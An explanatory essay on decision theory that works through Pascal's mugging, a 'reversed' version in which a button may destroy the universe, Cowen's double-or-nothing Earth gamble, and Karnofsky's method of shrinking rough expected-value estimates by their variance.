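# Reversed Pascal's mugging: expected value when an action may well destroy the universe

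## What is the reversed Pascal's mugging?

The reversed Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. Someone can take an action that will quite probably destroy the universe, but may instead be harmless and bring a small benefit. Nearly everyone would decline, but some rules for handling uncertainty give almost no weight to the probable destruction. One of these rules came from an attempt to solve an older puzzle, Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of something enormous determines a decision about five dollars.

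### Expected value

Both puzzles use expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, gives the example of a travel insurance policy that costs $10 and would refund $500 of air fare if used. The traveller thinks there is about a 1% chance of using it. Since 1% of $500 is $5, which is less than the price, the traveller should not buy the policy.

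Buying the policy has a 99% chance of leaving the traveller $10 worse off and a 1% chance of leaving them $490 better off, so its expected value in dollars is 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 490 = −5. Not buying has an expected value of 0. The expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so no single trip costs the traveller exactly $5. If the chance of a refund were 2%, buying and not buying would have the same expected value, and above 2% the policy would be worth having.

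Value need not mean money. Philosophers often measure it in "utils", units of how much an outcome matters, and calculate expected value in the same way. The trouble is that probability and value trade off against each other without limit. If an outcome becomes a thousand times less likely and a thousand times more valuable, its contribution to the expected value stays the same.

### The original mugging

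Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to live as a believer. A fairly easy reply is that there are many possible gods, who might reward quite different conduct, and since all the rewards are infinite, they arguably cancel out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, wanted a version with finite stakes, where this reply is much harder to make.

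In Yudkowsky's version (*Pascal's Mugging*, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger still. The threat is absurd and its probability is minute, but Yudkowsky's point was that the probability is not nearly small enough to offset the number of deaths. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, and a very short program can describe 3^^^^3. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1, multiplying it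 by 3^^^^3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. Replying that paying the stranger might just as well cause the deaths does not help much, because unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, the difference between them is also multiplied by 3^^^^3.

Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay. A person would laugh and walk on, but he worried about an AI that calculated strictly this way and had nothing in its code to stop it. In a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he explained that he meant the scenario to show a basic problem in combining conventional epistemology with conventional decision theory. A penalty of 20 bits makes a hypothesis about a million times less probable, which looks severe in everyday life, but the size of the universes a hypothesis can describe grows far faster than the penalty.

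In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the case into a short dialogue and replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers Pascal larger and larger returns on the contents of his wallet, ending at 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values a happy day and the wallet at 1 util each, and he puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in ten quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 utils for a wallet worth 1, so he hands it over. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the story with a friend who notices that the muggers name the reward only after asking their victim how likely he thinks they are to be honest. For any probability p above zero, there is some reward u for which p × u exceeds the value of the wallet, so a victim who answers truthfully and sets no limit on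 an outcome's value will lose his wallet every time. Most people conclude that something has gone wrong, but they disagree about whether to cap the values, drop the smallest probabilities or distrust the estimate itself.

### The reversed case

Suppose that pressing a button destroys the universe with probability p = 0.5. Destroying the universe is a loss of V = 1,000,000, while pressing the button and surviving yields a gain of b = 1. Not pressing yields 0. The probability is known, as it would be if a fair coin toss decided the outcome. This is the standing example.

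A person's ordinary actions do varying amounts of good and harm, mostly small. On the scale used here, 0 is the average value of these actions and 1 is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically fall from the average. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this unit in his 2011 GiveWell essay *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*. If the values follow a bell curve, about one ordinary action in six does at least as much good as b. The prize for pressing the button is therefore an unremarkable good deed that a person might do in an average week.

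The loss is a million times as large as the gain from the good deed. This figure understates the value of a universe, which contains everyone alive and everything they will ever do, but it keeps the arithmetic readable, and a larger one would only make pressing worse. The expected value of pressing is already 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1,000,000) = −499,999.5, while refusing only gives up a 50% chance of one good deed.

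The most important difference from the original mugging is the probability. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger one chance in ten quadrillion, and the button's chance of destroying everything is five quadrillion times higher. Even probabilities far below one half are nothing like a mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against one-in-a-million risks, and argues that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a risk is at least that probable. The button's chance of destroying everything is 500,000 times that threshold. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in the LessWrong discussion of GiveWell's essay. He had told colleagues to give up arguments from a small probability of a large impact. He wrote that his own concern with AI was different because he thought smarter-than-human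 intelligence had a very large probability of an extremely large impact. That estimate is disputable, but someone who holds it is not relying on a tiny probability, as Pascal was.

The person at the button also risks a vast loss for a small gain, whereas Pascal in Bostrom's dialogue is chasing a vast reward. Yudkowsky's mugger does threaten a loss, so the large probability is what separates the button from both versions of the mugging. There is also no swindler at the button, so its odds and stakes are facts about the button rather than someone's claims. In Russell's story, the muggers pick their number to fit the victim's probabilities, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the number.

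This reverses the mistake to be feared. A person who gives in to the mugger takes a remote possibility too seriously and pays five dollars or a wallet, and perhaps another wallet tomorrow. With the button, the danger is that someone who has learned to dismiss enormous stakes may dismiss these too, and press it despite a 50% chance of destroying the universe.

"Reversed Pascal's mugging" is an informal name with no settled definition. It is easy to confuse with "Pascal's reverse-mugging", which one LessWrong author uses for a story about a stranger who forbids a passer-by to pick apples in a park and threatens astronomically many deaths if he does. The probability in that story is still tiny, as in the original Pascal's mugging, but the victim only has to refrain from something instead of paying.

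### Evidence and spread

We need a few terms from probability to see how a rule could go wrong about the button, and an example about a picnic is enough to explain them.

Suppose it rains on 20 days in 100. That 20% is the prior, the probability a person gives to rain before seeing any evidence about today. The barometer then falls. Records show that it falls before 60% of wet days and 15% of dry ones, so a fall is four times as probable if rain is coming as it is if the day will stay dry. This 4 is the likelihood ratio. Of 100 days, 20 are wet and the barometer falls before 12 of them; 80 are dry and it falls before 12 of those. After a fall, rain and no rain are therefore equally likely, and the person's probability of rain rises from 20% to 50%. The 50% is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. The calculation is quicker with odds, because prior odds of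 1 to 4 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 4 give posterior odds of 1 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 1 would have left the odds unchanged, because a fall would then be equally probable before wet and dry days.

Suppose the picnic is worth 1 if the day is dry and −3 if it rains. Before the barometer fell, the picnic's expected value was 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2, so going was a mildly good idea. Afterwards it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, so the family should stay at home.

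Variance measures how widely the possible results scatter around the expected value. It is the average of their squared distances from the expected value, weighted by probability. After the barometer's fall, both results lie 2 away from the expected value of −1, so the variance is 4 and the standard deviation, its square root, is 2. In this example, the bad news raised the variance from 2.56 to 4 and lowered the expected value. Variance alone is not enough to decide whether to go, because a picnic worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it is dry would also have a variance of 4 at even odds, but its expected value would be 1.

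A prior can also describe a quantity, such as how good an action is or how well somebody will do in a test. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's essay at GiveWell (2011), gave the example of a person who scores 150 on an IQ test. Scores in the population have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 150 is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Some of that score was probably luck, so the sensible forecast for a second test is between 100 and 150. The unit of value in the standing example describes the same kind of prior. Before hearing anything about a particular action, a person expects its value to be around 0, give or take 1.

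The picnic can go well or badly even though the family knows the odds, and the spread of its possible results is outcome variance. Estimation error is the uncertainty about how accurately a single IQ score measures the person. Both can be expressed as a variance in the same units, so it is easy to put one in a formula that calls for the other.

### The puzzle

The button is like the picnic, but with a bigger possible loss. Its two possible results, 1 and −1,000,000, are each 500,000.5 away from the expected value, so the variance is about 250 billion. All of this is outcome variance, since the odds are known. The variance exists only because destruction isn't certain, since a button that was sure to end the universe would have one possible result and a variance of zero.

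Karnofsky, partly in response to Pascal's mugging, proposed pulling an estimate towards the prior, and pulling harder the rougher the estimate is. A cruder, mechanical version of his proposal would measure roughness by the spread of the stakes. Under this rule you would keep your wallet when the mugger asks for it, but the rule would also shrink the button's loss of 499,999.5 units to less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. A separate, certain reward of a hundred-thousandth of a unit would then be enough to justify pressing the button, which has an even chance of ending the universe.

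## What does expected value say when one outcome is the end of the universe?

If the button destroys the universe with probability p, at a loss of V, and otherwise yields a gain of b, the expected value of pressing it is

(1 − p)b − pV.

With the standing example's numbers, this is the −499,999.5 already calculated, so a person who maximises expected value leaves the button alone.

They would leave it alone at far better odds too. Pressing and not pressing are equally good when (1 − p)b = pV. Collecting the terms in p gives b = p(b + V), so the break-even probability is

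b/(b + V).

In the standing example, the break-even probability is 1/1,000,001, or just under one in a million. Pressing the button is worthwhile only if the risk is lower than that. Each percentage point of risk lowers the expected value by about 10,000 units, so a button with a 40% chance of destroying the universe would be much better than one with a 50% chance (−399,999.4 against −499,999.5), though pressing it would still be a very bad choice.

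The formula works for small decisions as well. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone who would like to take a walk but has heard that deer are trampling gardens in the area. Their garden is worth ten walks to them, and they can protect it by staying at home. If they go out and the deer come, they gain a walk and lose the garden, which leaves them nine walks worse off than staying. With b = 1 and V = 9, the break-even probability is 10%. Even if the gardener can't estimate the probability that the deer will come, they still have to go or stay, and by the standard of expected value, going only makes sense if that probability is below 10%. In the same way, someone who presses the button is acting as if its chance of destroying the universe were below one in a million, or as if the universe were worth much less than V.

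### How much is the universe worth?

Destroying the universe means losing its future, so V is all the good in that future minus all the bad. The figure of 1,000,000 is invented, and nobody can reliably estimate the real one.

At even odds, the size of V hardly matters. Pressing is worthwhile only if V is less than b(1 − p)/p, which is 1 when p = 0.5, so the entire future would have to be worth less than one good deed. Even if V were only 10, pressing would have an expected value of −4.5. The size of V matters more when the risk is small: at one in 100,000, pressing has an expected value of about −9 if V is 1,000,000, and about 0.9 if V is 10,000.

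One reason to choose a lower figure is that the universe may end soon anyway. If it already had a 90% chance of ending tomorrow from some other cause, the button would put only a tenth as much value at risk. A more disputed reason is the view that a person who is never born has lost nothing, so the button can harm only those alive when someone presses it. On that view, V is the value of the rest of their lives. If this is a thousandth of the original figure, V is 1,000 and the expected value of pressing is −499.5. The break-even probability rises a thousandfold to about one in a thousand, which is still far below 50%.

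V could also be negative. If the rest of history would contain more suffering than happiness, ending it would count as a gain. With V = −1,000,000, pressing has an expected value of 500,000.5, and a button that was certain to destroy the universe would have an even higher expected value. A person who reaches this conclusion has handled the risk correctly but disagrees with most people about what the future is worth.

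In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), the philosopher R. N. Smart turned this into an objection to Karl Popper's proposal that we should seek the least avoidable suffering rather than the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and Popper's principle would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought this "benevolent world-exploder" would plainly be wicked. The ruler might also be breaking Popper's principles against tyranny and intolerance, but Smart replied that anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously should override them, because tyranny leads to misery in the long run and the explosion would leave no one alive to suffer it.

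Someone with this view, now called a negative utilitarian, gives happiness no weight. For them, V is negative if the future contains any suffering, however good it is otherwise. A traditional utilitarian subtracts the suffering from the happiness, and can object that the ruler destroys many enjoyable lives. Smart wondered in a footnote whether it might also be wrong to deprive the unborn of conscious experience, which he thought remarkable in itself, but he found the metaphysics behind this feeling odd.

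The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) argues that traditional utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to this kind of objection. It too favours destruction if the future will be bad on balance, or if somebody could kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings. He also thinks that sentient beings on Earth, taken together, already fare terribly, and he supports this partly by citing two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7 but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which one rated 3 and the other −8. Knutsson calls these ratings judgement calls. If two specialists can't agree on whether a chicken's life is good or bad overall, nobody should be very confident about the total value of all future lives.

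V can be an average over possible futures, so being unsure how good the future will be doesn't make V zero. A 75% chance of a future worth 2,000,000 and a 25% chance of one worth −2,000,000 gives an expected loss of 1,000,000, as in the standing example. Bad possible futures lower V, but they reverse the decision only if they outweigh the good ones.

### If the loss is infinite

If the future would last forever and contain infinite value, then (1 − p)b − pV is minus infinity for every p above zero. A 50% risk has the same expected value as a 40% risk or a one-in-a-trillion risk. Pressing may not even have a lower expected value than not pressing, because if staying in bed has some minute chance of contributing to the end of the universe, its expected value is minus infinity too.

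Standard expected value theory can't properly compare some gambles with infinite outcomes. In *Surreal Decisions*, the philosophers Chen and Rubio (2020) show this with two coin-toss games. Heads gives an infinite payoff in both, but tails wins 10,000 in the first and loses 10,000 in the second. The first game is obviously better, yet both have infinite expected value. A gamble with a 90% chance of infinite good and a 10% chance of infinite harm also ought to beat one with the odds reversed, but infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the theory can't rank them.

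Chen and Rubio's remedy uses surreal numbers, a system devised by the mathematician John Conway that includes infinite numbers and lets them follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If ω is one of these infinite numbers, half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more than ω, and ω − ω is 0. Suppose destroying the universe is a loss of ω and pressing a button without destroying it is a gain of 1. A button with a 50% risk is then worth 0.5 − 0.5ω, and one with a 40% risk is worth 0.6 − 0.4ω, which is better. Chen and Rubio prove that preferences meeting their conditions can be represented this way when there are finitely many options, and they leave infinitely many possible outcomes to later work. They also mention a 2007 proposal by Paul Bartha, who compares infinite values by their ratios and likewise ranks a larger chance of an infinite outcome above a smaller one.

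These repairs let us rank the risks again, but they don't make any ordinary risk acceptable. The break-even probability is now 1/(1 + ω), which is smaller than every positive real number. A person would have to give up any finite good to reduce a one-in-a-trillion risk to one in two trillion. Chen and Rubio describe a believer with preferences like this. She thinks that Odin is the true god with probability 0.6 and Ra with probability 0.4, and no sum of money would persuade her to worship Ra. That seems tolerable in someone choosing a religion, but a person who treated every remote threat to the universe this way would never do anything except try to reduce those threats.

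### Double or nothing

The prize so far has been one good deed. A larger prize raises the break-even probability, which reaches V/(V + V), or 50%, if b is as large as V. Someone maximizing expected value would then accept a risk of nearly 50% of destroying everything.

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2022) offered Bankman-Fried, who was then running the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a hypothetical gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. His one substantial caveat was that the two Earths must not interact. People from the first might have colonised the second eventually, so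 copying the Earth wouldn't double its value. Otherwise, he was willing to "take the pure hypothetical". He never gave a plain yes, but when Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

The arithmetic supports him. If everything is worth 1 now, playing once has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. In the units of the standing example, that gain is worth 20,000 good deeds. The chance of destruction is almost the same as the button's, so the answer differs only because of the size of the prize.

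Each further round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 and the chance of survival by 0.51:

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | about 1 in 17 billion | about 34 billion | 2.00 |

After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but everything has disappeared in about 839 cases out of 840. The remaining case contains 1,024 Earths, which account for all of the expected value. To double the expected value, the player has to accept a one in 17 billion chance of survival.

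Someone who maximises expected value and may play as often as they like also has no best plan. Whatever number of rounds they choose, one more would have a higher expected value. But if they never stop, they will lose everything with probability 1, so playing forever is worth nothing and is the worst plan of all.

### Can it be right to lose almost every time?

A choice can be reasonable even if it will probably turn out badly. *On expected utility, part 2* defends this with a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second option fails 99 times in 100, but its expected value is ten lives.

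Part of the defence is that a small probability can be broken into a series of larger ones. Suppose a person is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or nobody. Over seven tosses in a row, saving one person for certain is then as good as a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 offers a higher probability and more lives, so it must be better than saving one person for certain.

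Cowen's repeated game has the same structure. A person who would want to play the second round after winning the first should be willing to sign up for both before starting. Otherwise they might pay a dollar to cancel the second round, win the first, and then pay another dollar to reinstate the second.

Another argument in the essay uses an urn with 100 numbered balls. Suppose drawing ball 1 would save 1,000 people. It makes no difference to each of them whether their rescue depends on ball 1 or ball 2, since the two are equally likely to be drawn. We can therefore spread the rescues out until drawing any ball would save ten people, and saving ten for certain is clearly better than saving one.

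The same rearrangement makes Cowen's gamble look safe. Of 100 equally likely balls, 51 have two Earths each and 49 have none. Moving one Earth from 49 of the winning balls to the 49 losing ones leaves two balls with two Earths and the rest with one. If moving Earths between equally likely balls doesn't change a gamble's value, the original gamble is as good as keeping the Earth for certain and having a 2% chance of another, which few people would refuse.

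The weak point is the claim that moving an Earth changes nothing. Each drowning person has their own life to lose, whichever ball saves them, but someone may reasonably think that an Earth matters more when there would otherwise be nothing than when there is already another one. If so, the second Earth is worth less than the first, and the break-even formula shows that even a small difference can make the bet not worth taking. At a 49% risk, the prize must be worth at least 0.49/0.51, or about 96%, of what is at stake, so a person who values a second Earth at 95% of the first should decline even if they are neutral about risk. Bankman-Fried's caveat about colonisation could be enough on its own to bring the second Earth's value below that threshold.

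The essay also considers what the people affected would want, which counts against Cowen's gamble. If 1,000 people are drowning, saving one of them at random gives each a 0.1% chance of living. The riskier option raises this to 1%, so they would all choose it. In Cowen's game, everybody on Earth survives if nobody plays, but has only a 51% chance of surviving if somebody does. The people on the second Earth would be new, so it adds nothing for someone who counts only existing people. On that view, b is 0 and no risk of losing the first Earth is worth taking.

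People who do think that a second Earth would double the value of everything have a harder time refusing. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night.

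Each trade looks good, even though the whole series looks disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must accept one of three uncomfortable positions. On a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something large enough. On a timid theory, a slight increase in risk is sometimes not worth taking, no matter how much there is to gain. On the third kind of theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first. Expected value is reckless if there is no upper limit on value. *On expected utility, part 2* concedes the same point and treats it as a warning sign. Someone who keeps playing Cowen's game will end up like Bostrom's Pascal, having exchanged what they had for a tiny chance of something vast.

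Timidity has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version would save 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where it worked, it would save only 999. That change seems well worth making. It can be repeated, each time multiplying the larger number of lives by ten and reducing the smaller number by one. After 1,000 steps, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a gigantic number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this machine is no better than the original, even though every step seemed to be an improvement.

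The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. Oddly, the importance of helping people here could then depend on how well things have gone in distant galaxies, because a universe already near the limit has little room for improvement. A limit doesn't necessarily prevent much gambling, either. If value rises in proportion to the number of Earths until it reaches 1,000 times its present level, a person who maximises expected value will still play nine rounds, by which time there is only a 0.23% chance that anything survives. They decline the tenth because a 51% chance of 1,000 is worth 510, less than the 512 they already have. To rule out the first round, the limit would have to be less than twice what the Earth is worth now.

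Other critics reject risk neutrality. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience* that he would have tried to persuade Bankman-Fried to value each additional dollar less than the last, so that $1 billion in hand would be better than an even chance of $15 billion or ruin. He thought Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk had probably helped cause the collapse. Cowen (2024) records in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* that in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan called Bankman-Fried "a man willing to flip a coin" over the existence of life on earth.

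Aaronson was writing about money, and a supporter of expected value can agree with him about that, because a second billion usually does less good than the first. In Cowen's gamble, winning doubles the value itself by stipulation, so anyone who refuses it needs a rule that is cautious about value as well as money.

In practice, nobody could trust that the game worked as described, and Bankman-Fried himself asked how anyone would know. Pressing the button in the standing example is a mistake unless the stated risk is about 500,000 times too high, but in Cowen's gamble the chance of destruction is only one percentage point below break-even. If that chance were 51% instead of 49%, the expected gain of 20,000 would become an expected loss of 20,000.

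## How does weighting an estimate by its variance work?

Expected value gives a clear answer about the button because we know its odds and stakes. Donors choosing between charities have to estimate both, and an estimate can easily be ten times too high. Karnofsky's 2011 GiveWell essay is about how much to trust such estimates.

Karnofsky was arguing with people who took such estimates more or less at face value. One example was a 2010 argument by Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes giving to highly effective charities. Crouch discussed a charity that spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes, which a published estimate said cost $3.40 for each year of healthy life gained. He argued that even if the charity wasted the rest of its money, the cost would rise only to $4.60, which is still very cheap, so he could recommend it without looking into the other 26%.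 This reasoning is sound if the $3.40 figure is right, but Karnofsky objected that the figure was itself rough, and dividing it by 0.74 doesn't make it more reliable.

A rough estimate can mislead even if it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Suppose 90 charities do no good and nine do 2 units of good each. An evaluator's estimates are 2 too low, exactly right or 2 too high, equally often. Thirty of the useless charities will then have an estimate of 2, and so will three of the good ones. The average value of those 33 charities is only 0.18, because useless charities are so common that most of the estimates of 2 are overestimates.

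### Restaurants and beers

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants on Yelp. One has 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars, and the other has three reviews averaging 5. Most people would trust the first more, despite its lower average.

Yelp did not publish its method, but BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by their reviews, did. If a beer has n reviews with an average of R, its score is

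(nR + kC)/(n + k),

where C is the average for all beers on the list, then 3.66, and k is 10. In effect, the site gives every beer ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars each. A beer with a single five-star review scores 3.78, one with ten scores 4.33, and one with 100 scores 4.88. If we put the two restaurants through the same formula, the one with three reviews scores 3.97 and the one with 200 scores 4.70.

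BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews rather than one or 100, though the number affects the rankings. With ten (k = 10), a beer with ten five-star reviews scores 4.33 and ranks below a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.5, which scores 4.46. With k = 1, the first beer ranks higher, at 4.88 against 4.50. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a larger number, and that little-known beers with high ratings overtook the mainstream ones when the site lowered it.

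### The formula

An estimate of how much good a charity does doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed another measure of its reliability. He used the variance of the estimate's error. He credited the mathematics to Dario Amodei, whose analysis derives the adjustment from Bayes' rule. GiveWell published the analysis with the essay.

Let t be the true value of an action. The prior for t is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Someone then produces an estimate m, whose error is also a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each possible t is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of getting the estimate m if t were the true value:

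exp(−(t − μ)²/2τ²) × exp(−(m − t)²/2s²).

Multiplying the two exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is still a quadratic in t, so the posterior is another bell curve, and completing the square gives its mean:

(μ/τ² + m/s²)/(1/τ² + 1/s²).

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by one over its variance. BeerAdvocate's formula works the same way. The average of n independent reviews has 1/n the variance of a single review, so its weight is proportional to n.

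Amodei illustrated the result with men's heights, assuming a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose someone measures Allan and Bob by a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 30 inches, and gets 100 inches for Allan and 20 for Bob. The prior has 100 times the weight of the measurement, so the best estimates of their heights are 69.3 and 68.5 inches. Allan's measurement is five times Bob's, but we should expect him to be less than an inch taller. For charities, Amodei applied the formula to the logarithm of cost-effectiveness, so that an error multiplies the true figure by some factor instead of adding to it.

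With the unit of value used for the button, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the formula reduces to

m/(1 + s²).

Karnofsky charted what happens to an estimate of 10, ten standard deviations better than an average action, as its error grows. The formula gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the error (s) | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 9.9 |
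| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

If the error is small, we can take the estimate almost literally. If the error is as large as the prior's spread, the answer is halfway between the prior's mean and the estimate. If the error is as large as the estimate itself, so that 0 is only one standard deviation away, we should almost ignore the estimate.

### Why bigger claims count for less

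Karnofsky treated the mugger's threat as an estimate of this last kind. Someone claims that handing over the money has a value of X, but the claim has so little behind it that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X. He therefore set the error's standard deviation to X as well, and the formula becomes

X/(X² + 1),

which is just under 1/X for large X. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, a claim of 100 about 0.01, and a claim of a million about a millionth. Karnofsky found this intuitive. He thought that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, which in turn should carry more weight than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

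Weighting by variance differs from the usual way of being cautious, which is to assume the claim is 99.99% likely to be nonsense and multiply it by 0.0001. For a claim of 100, both methods give about 0.01. For a claim of a million, the fixed discount leaves 100 units, easily enough to make a person pay, while Karnofsky's formula leaves a millionth of a unit.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by X gives 1/(X + 1/X). The denominator is smallest when X = 1, so a claim this rough is never worth more than 0.5, and beyond X = 1 a higher claim is worth less. Karnofsky pointed out this peak later that year in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. The muggers in Russell's story can always win by raising their offer, but under this formula an offer is most persuasive at X = 1, the value of one ordinary good deed.

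This depends on the error growing as fast as the estimate. Karnofsky defended that assumption for back-of-the-envelope estimates, where he thought the probability that the true value is 0 or less stays about the same however large the estimate. If that probability is 16%, an estimate of 1 has a likely range of 0 to 2, and an estimate of 1,000 has a likely range of 0 to 2,000. Ord, commenting on the follow-up at GiveWell, doubted that the error would grow so quickly and suggested X/2 or the square root of X for an estimate of X. With an error of X/2, the formula still peaks, at a value of 1 when X = 2. With the square root, it becomes X/(1 + X), so a bigger claim always counts for slightly more, but never for more than 1, the value of one good deed.

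### Why it was attractive

Karnofsky introduced the GiveWell essay to readers of LessWrong as a "solution" to Pascal's mugging that, as far as he knew, nobody had proposed before. The method doesn't require anyone to set an upper limit on value or ignore small probabilities. The victim doesn't have to decide how likely the mugger is to be lying, because the size of the possible error determines how much to discount the estimate.

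The same formula handles more ordinary cases. Karnofsky describes someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who makes a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Taken literally, the guess is a reason to let the child drown. If one life is worth 1 unit and the guess of 2 has an error of 2, the formula reduces the guess to 0.4, so rescuing the child is better.

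Weighting estimates by their variance also seemed to explain why some warnings deserve more attention than others. *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), a philosophy blog post published the same day as Karnofsky's, called the result important and intuitive. Its author had long been suspicious of treating a subjective guess that some futuristic technology has an X% chance of destroying the world as equivalent to a well-established X% chance of a large asteroid strike. On Karnofsky's account, we should give the asteroid figure almost its full weight and barely change our views in response to the guess.

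Shrinking noisy estimates was already an accepted statistical practice. Chen (2022), an econometrician, writes that applied economists often do this to allow for imprecision and make better decisions. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, connects Karnofsky's argument with a problem that Smith and Winkler described formally in 2006. People who pick the option with the highest estimate tend to be disappointed, because it ranked highest partly through error. If 100 charities all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. Smith and Winkler's remedy was to start with a prior, update it on the estimates and choose the option with the highest posterior mean.

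GiveWell still worries about this. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that GiveWell mostly guards against the problem by adjusting key inputs sceptically. For vitamin A supplements, for instance, it moves the measured effects of treatment closer to what its staff consider plausible.

### What Karnofsky did and did not claim

Ord thought the original GiveWell essay conflated two questions, whether to choose the action with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. Karnofsky accepted that he was disputing only the calculation. He still aims to do as much expected good as possible and considers himself risk-neutral in his giving, so his formula is not a kind of risk aversion. It isn't pessimistic either, because it raises very bad estimates as much as it lowers very good ones. For example, an estimate of −10 with an error of 10 becomes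 −0.1.

He also thought that people could rarely make the adjustment with an explicit formula. The formula requires a prior, and it isn't clear whether a deworming charity's prior should be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind. Nobody has reliable figures for any of them. The assumed spread of cost-effectiveness among charities also makes a large difference. David Barry, a commenter on the essay, supposed that a charity which saves a life for $100 is just inside the top 5%. A typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities cover a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, but about $260 if they cover only a tenfold range.

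Karnofsky preferred to use an intuitive prior, which he thought reflected far more experience than he could write down, and to say openly that it was an intuition. He admitted that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to. Amodei said the mathematics was meant to show that literal estimates mislead, and that it was much harder to use for precise calculation. Coverage Critic doubts that an intuitive adjustment deserves to be called Bayesian. On this view, someone who has a prior can draw it, however poorly justified it is, and do the calculation. Someone who can't is using ordinary good judgement, and calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

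Karnofsky thought that people without a precise prior still shouldn't take rough estimates literally. Everyone has some experience of what their actions usually achieve, and even a vague prior can matter when an estimate is much vaguer. Suppose the prior's standard deviation is 10 instead of 1. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 then shrinks only to 5, but an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 still shrinks to about 0.1.

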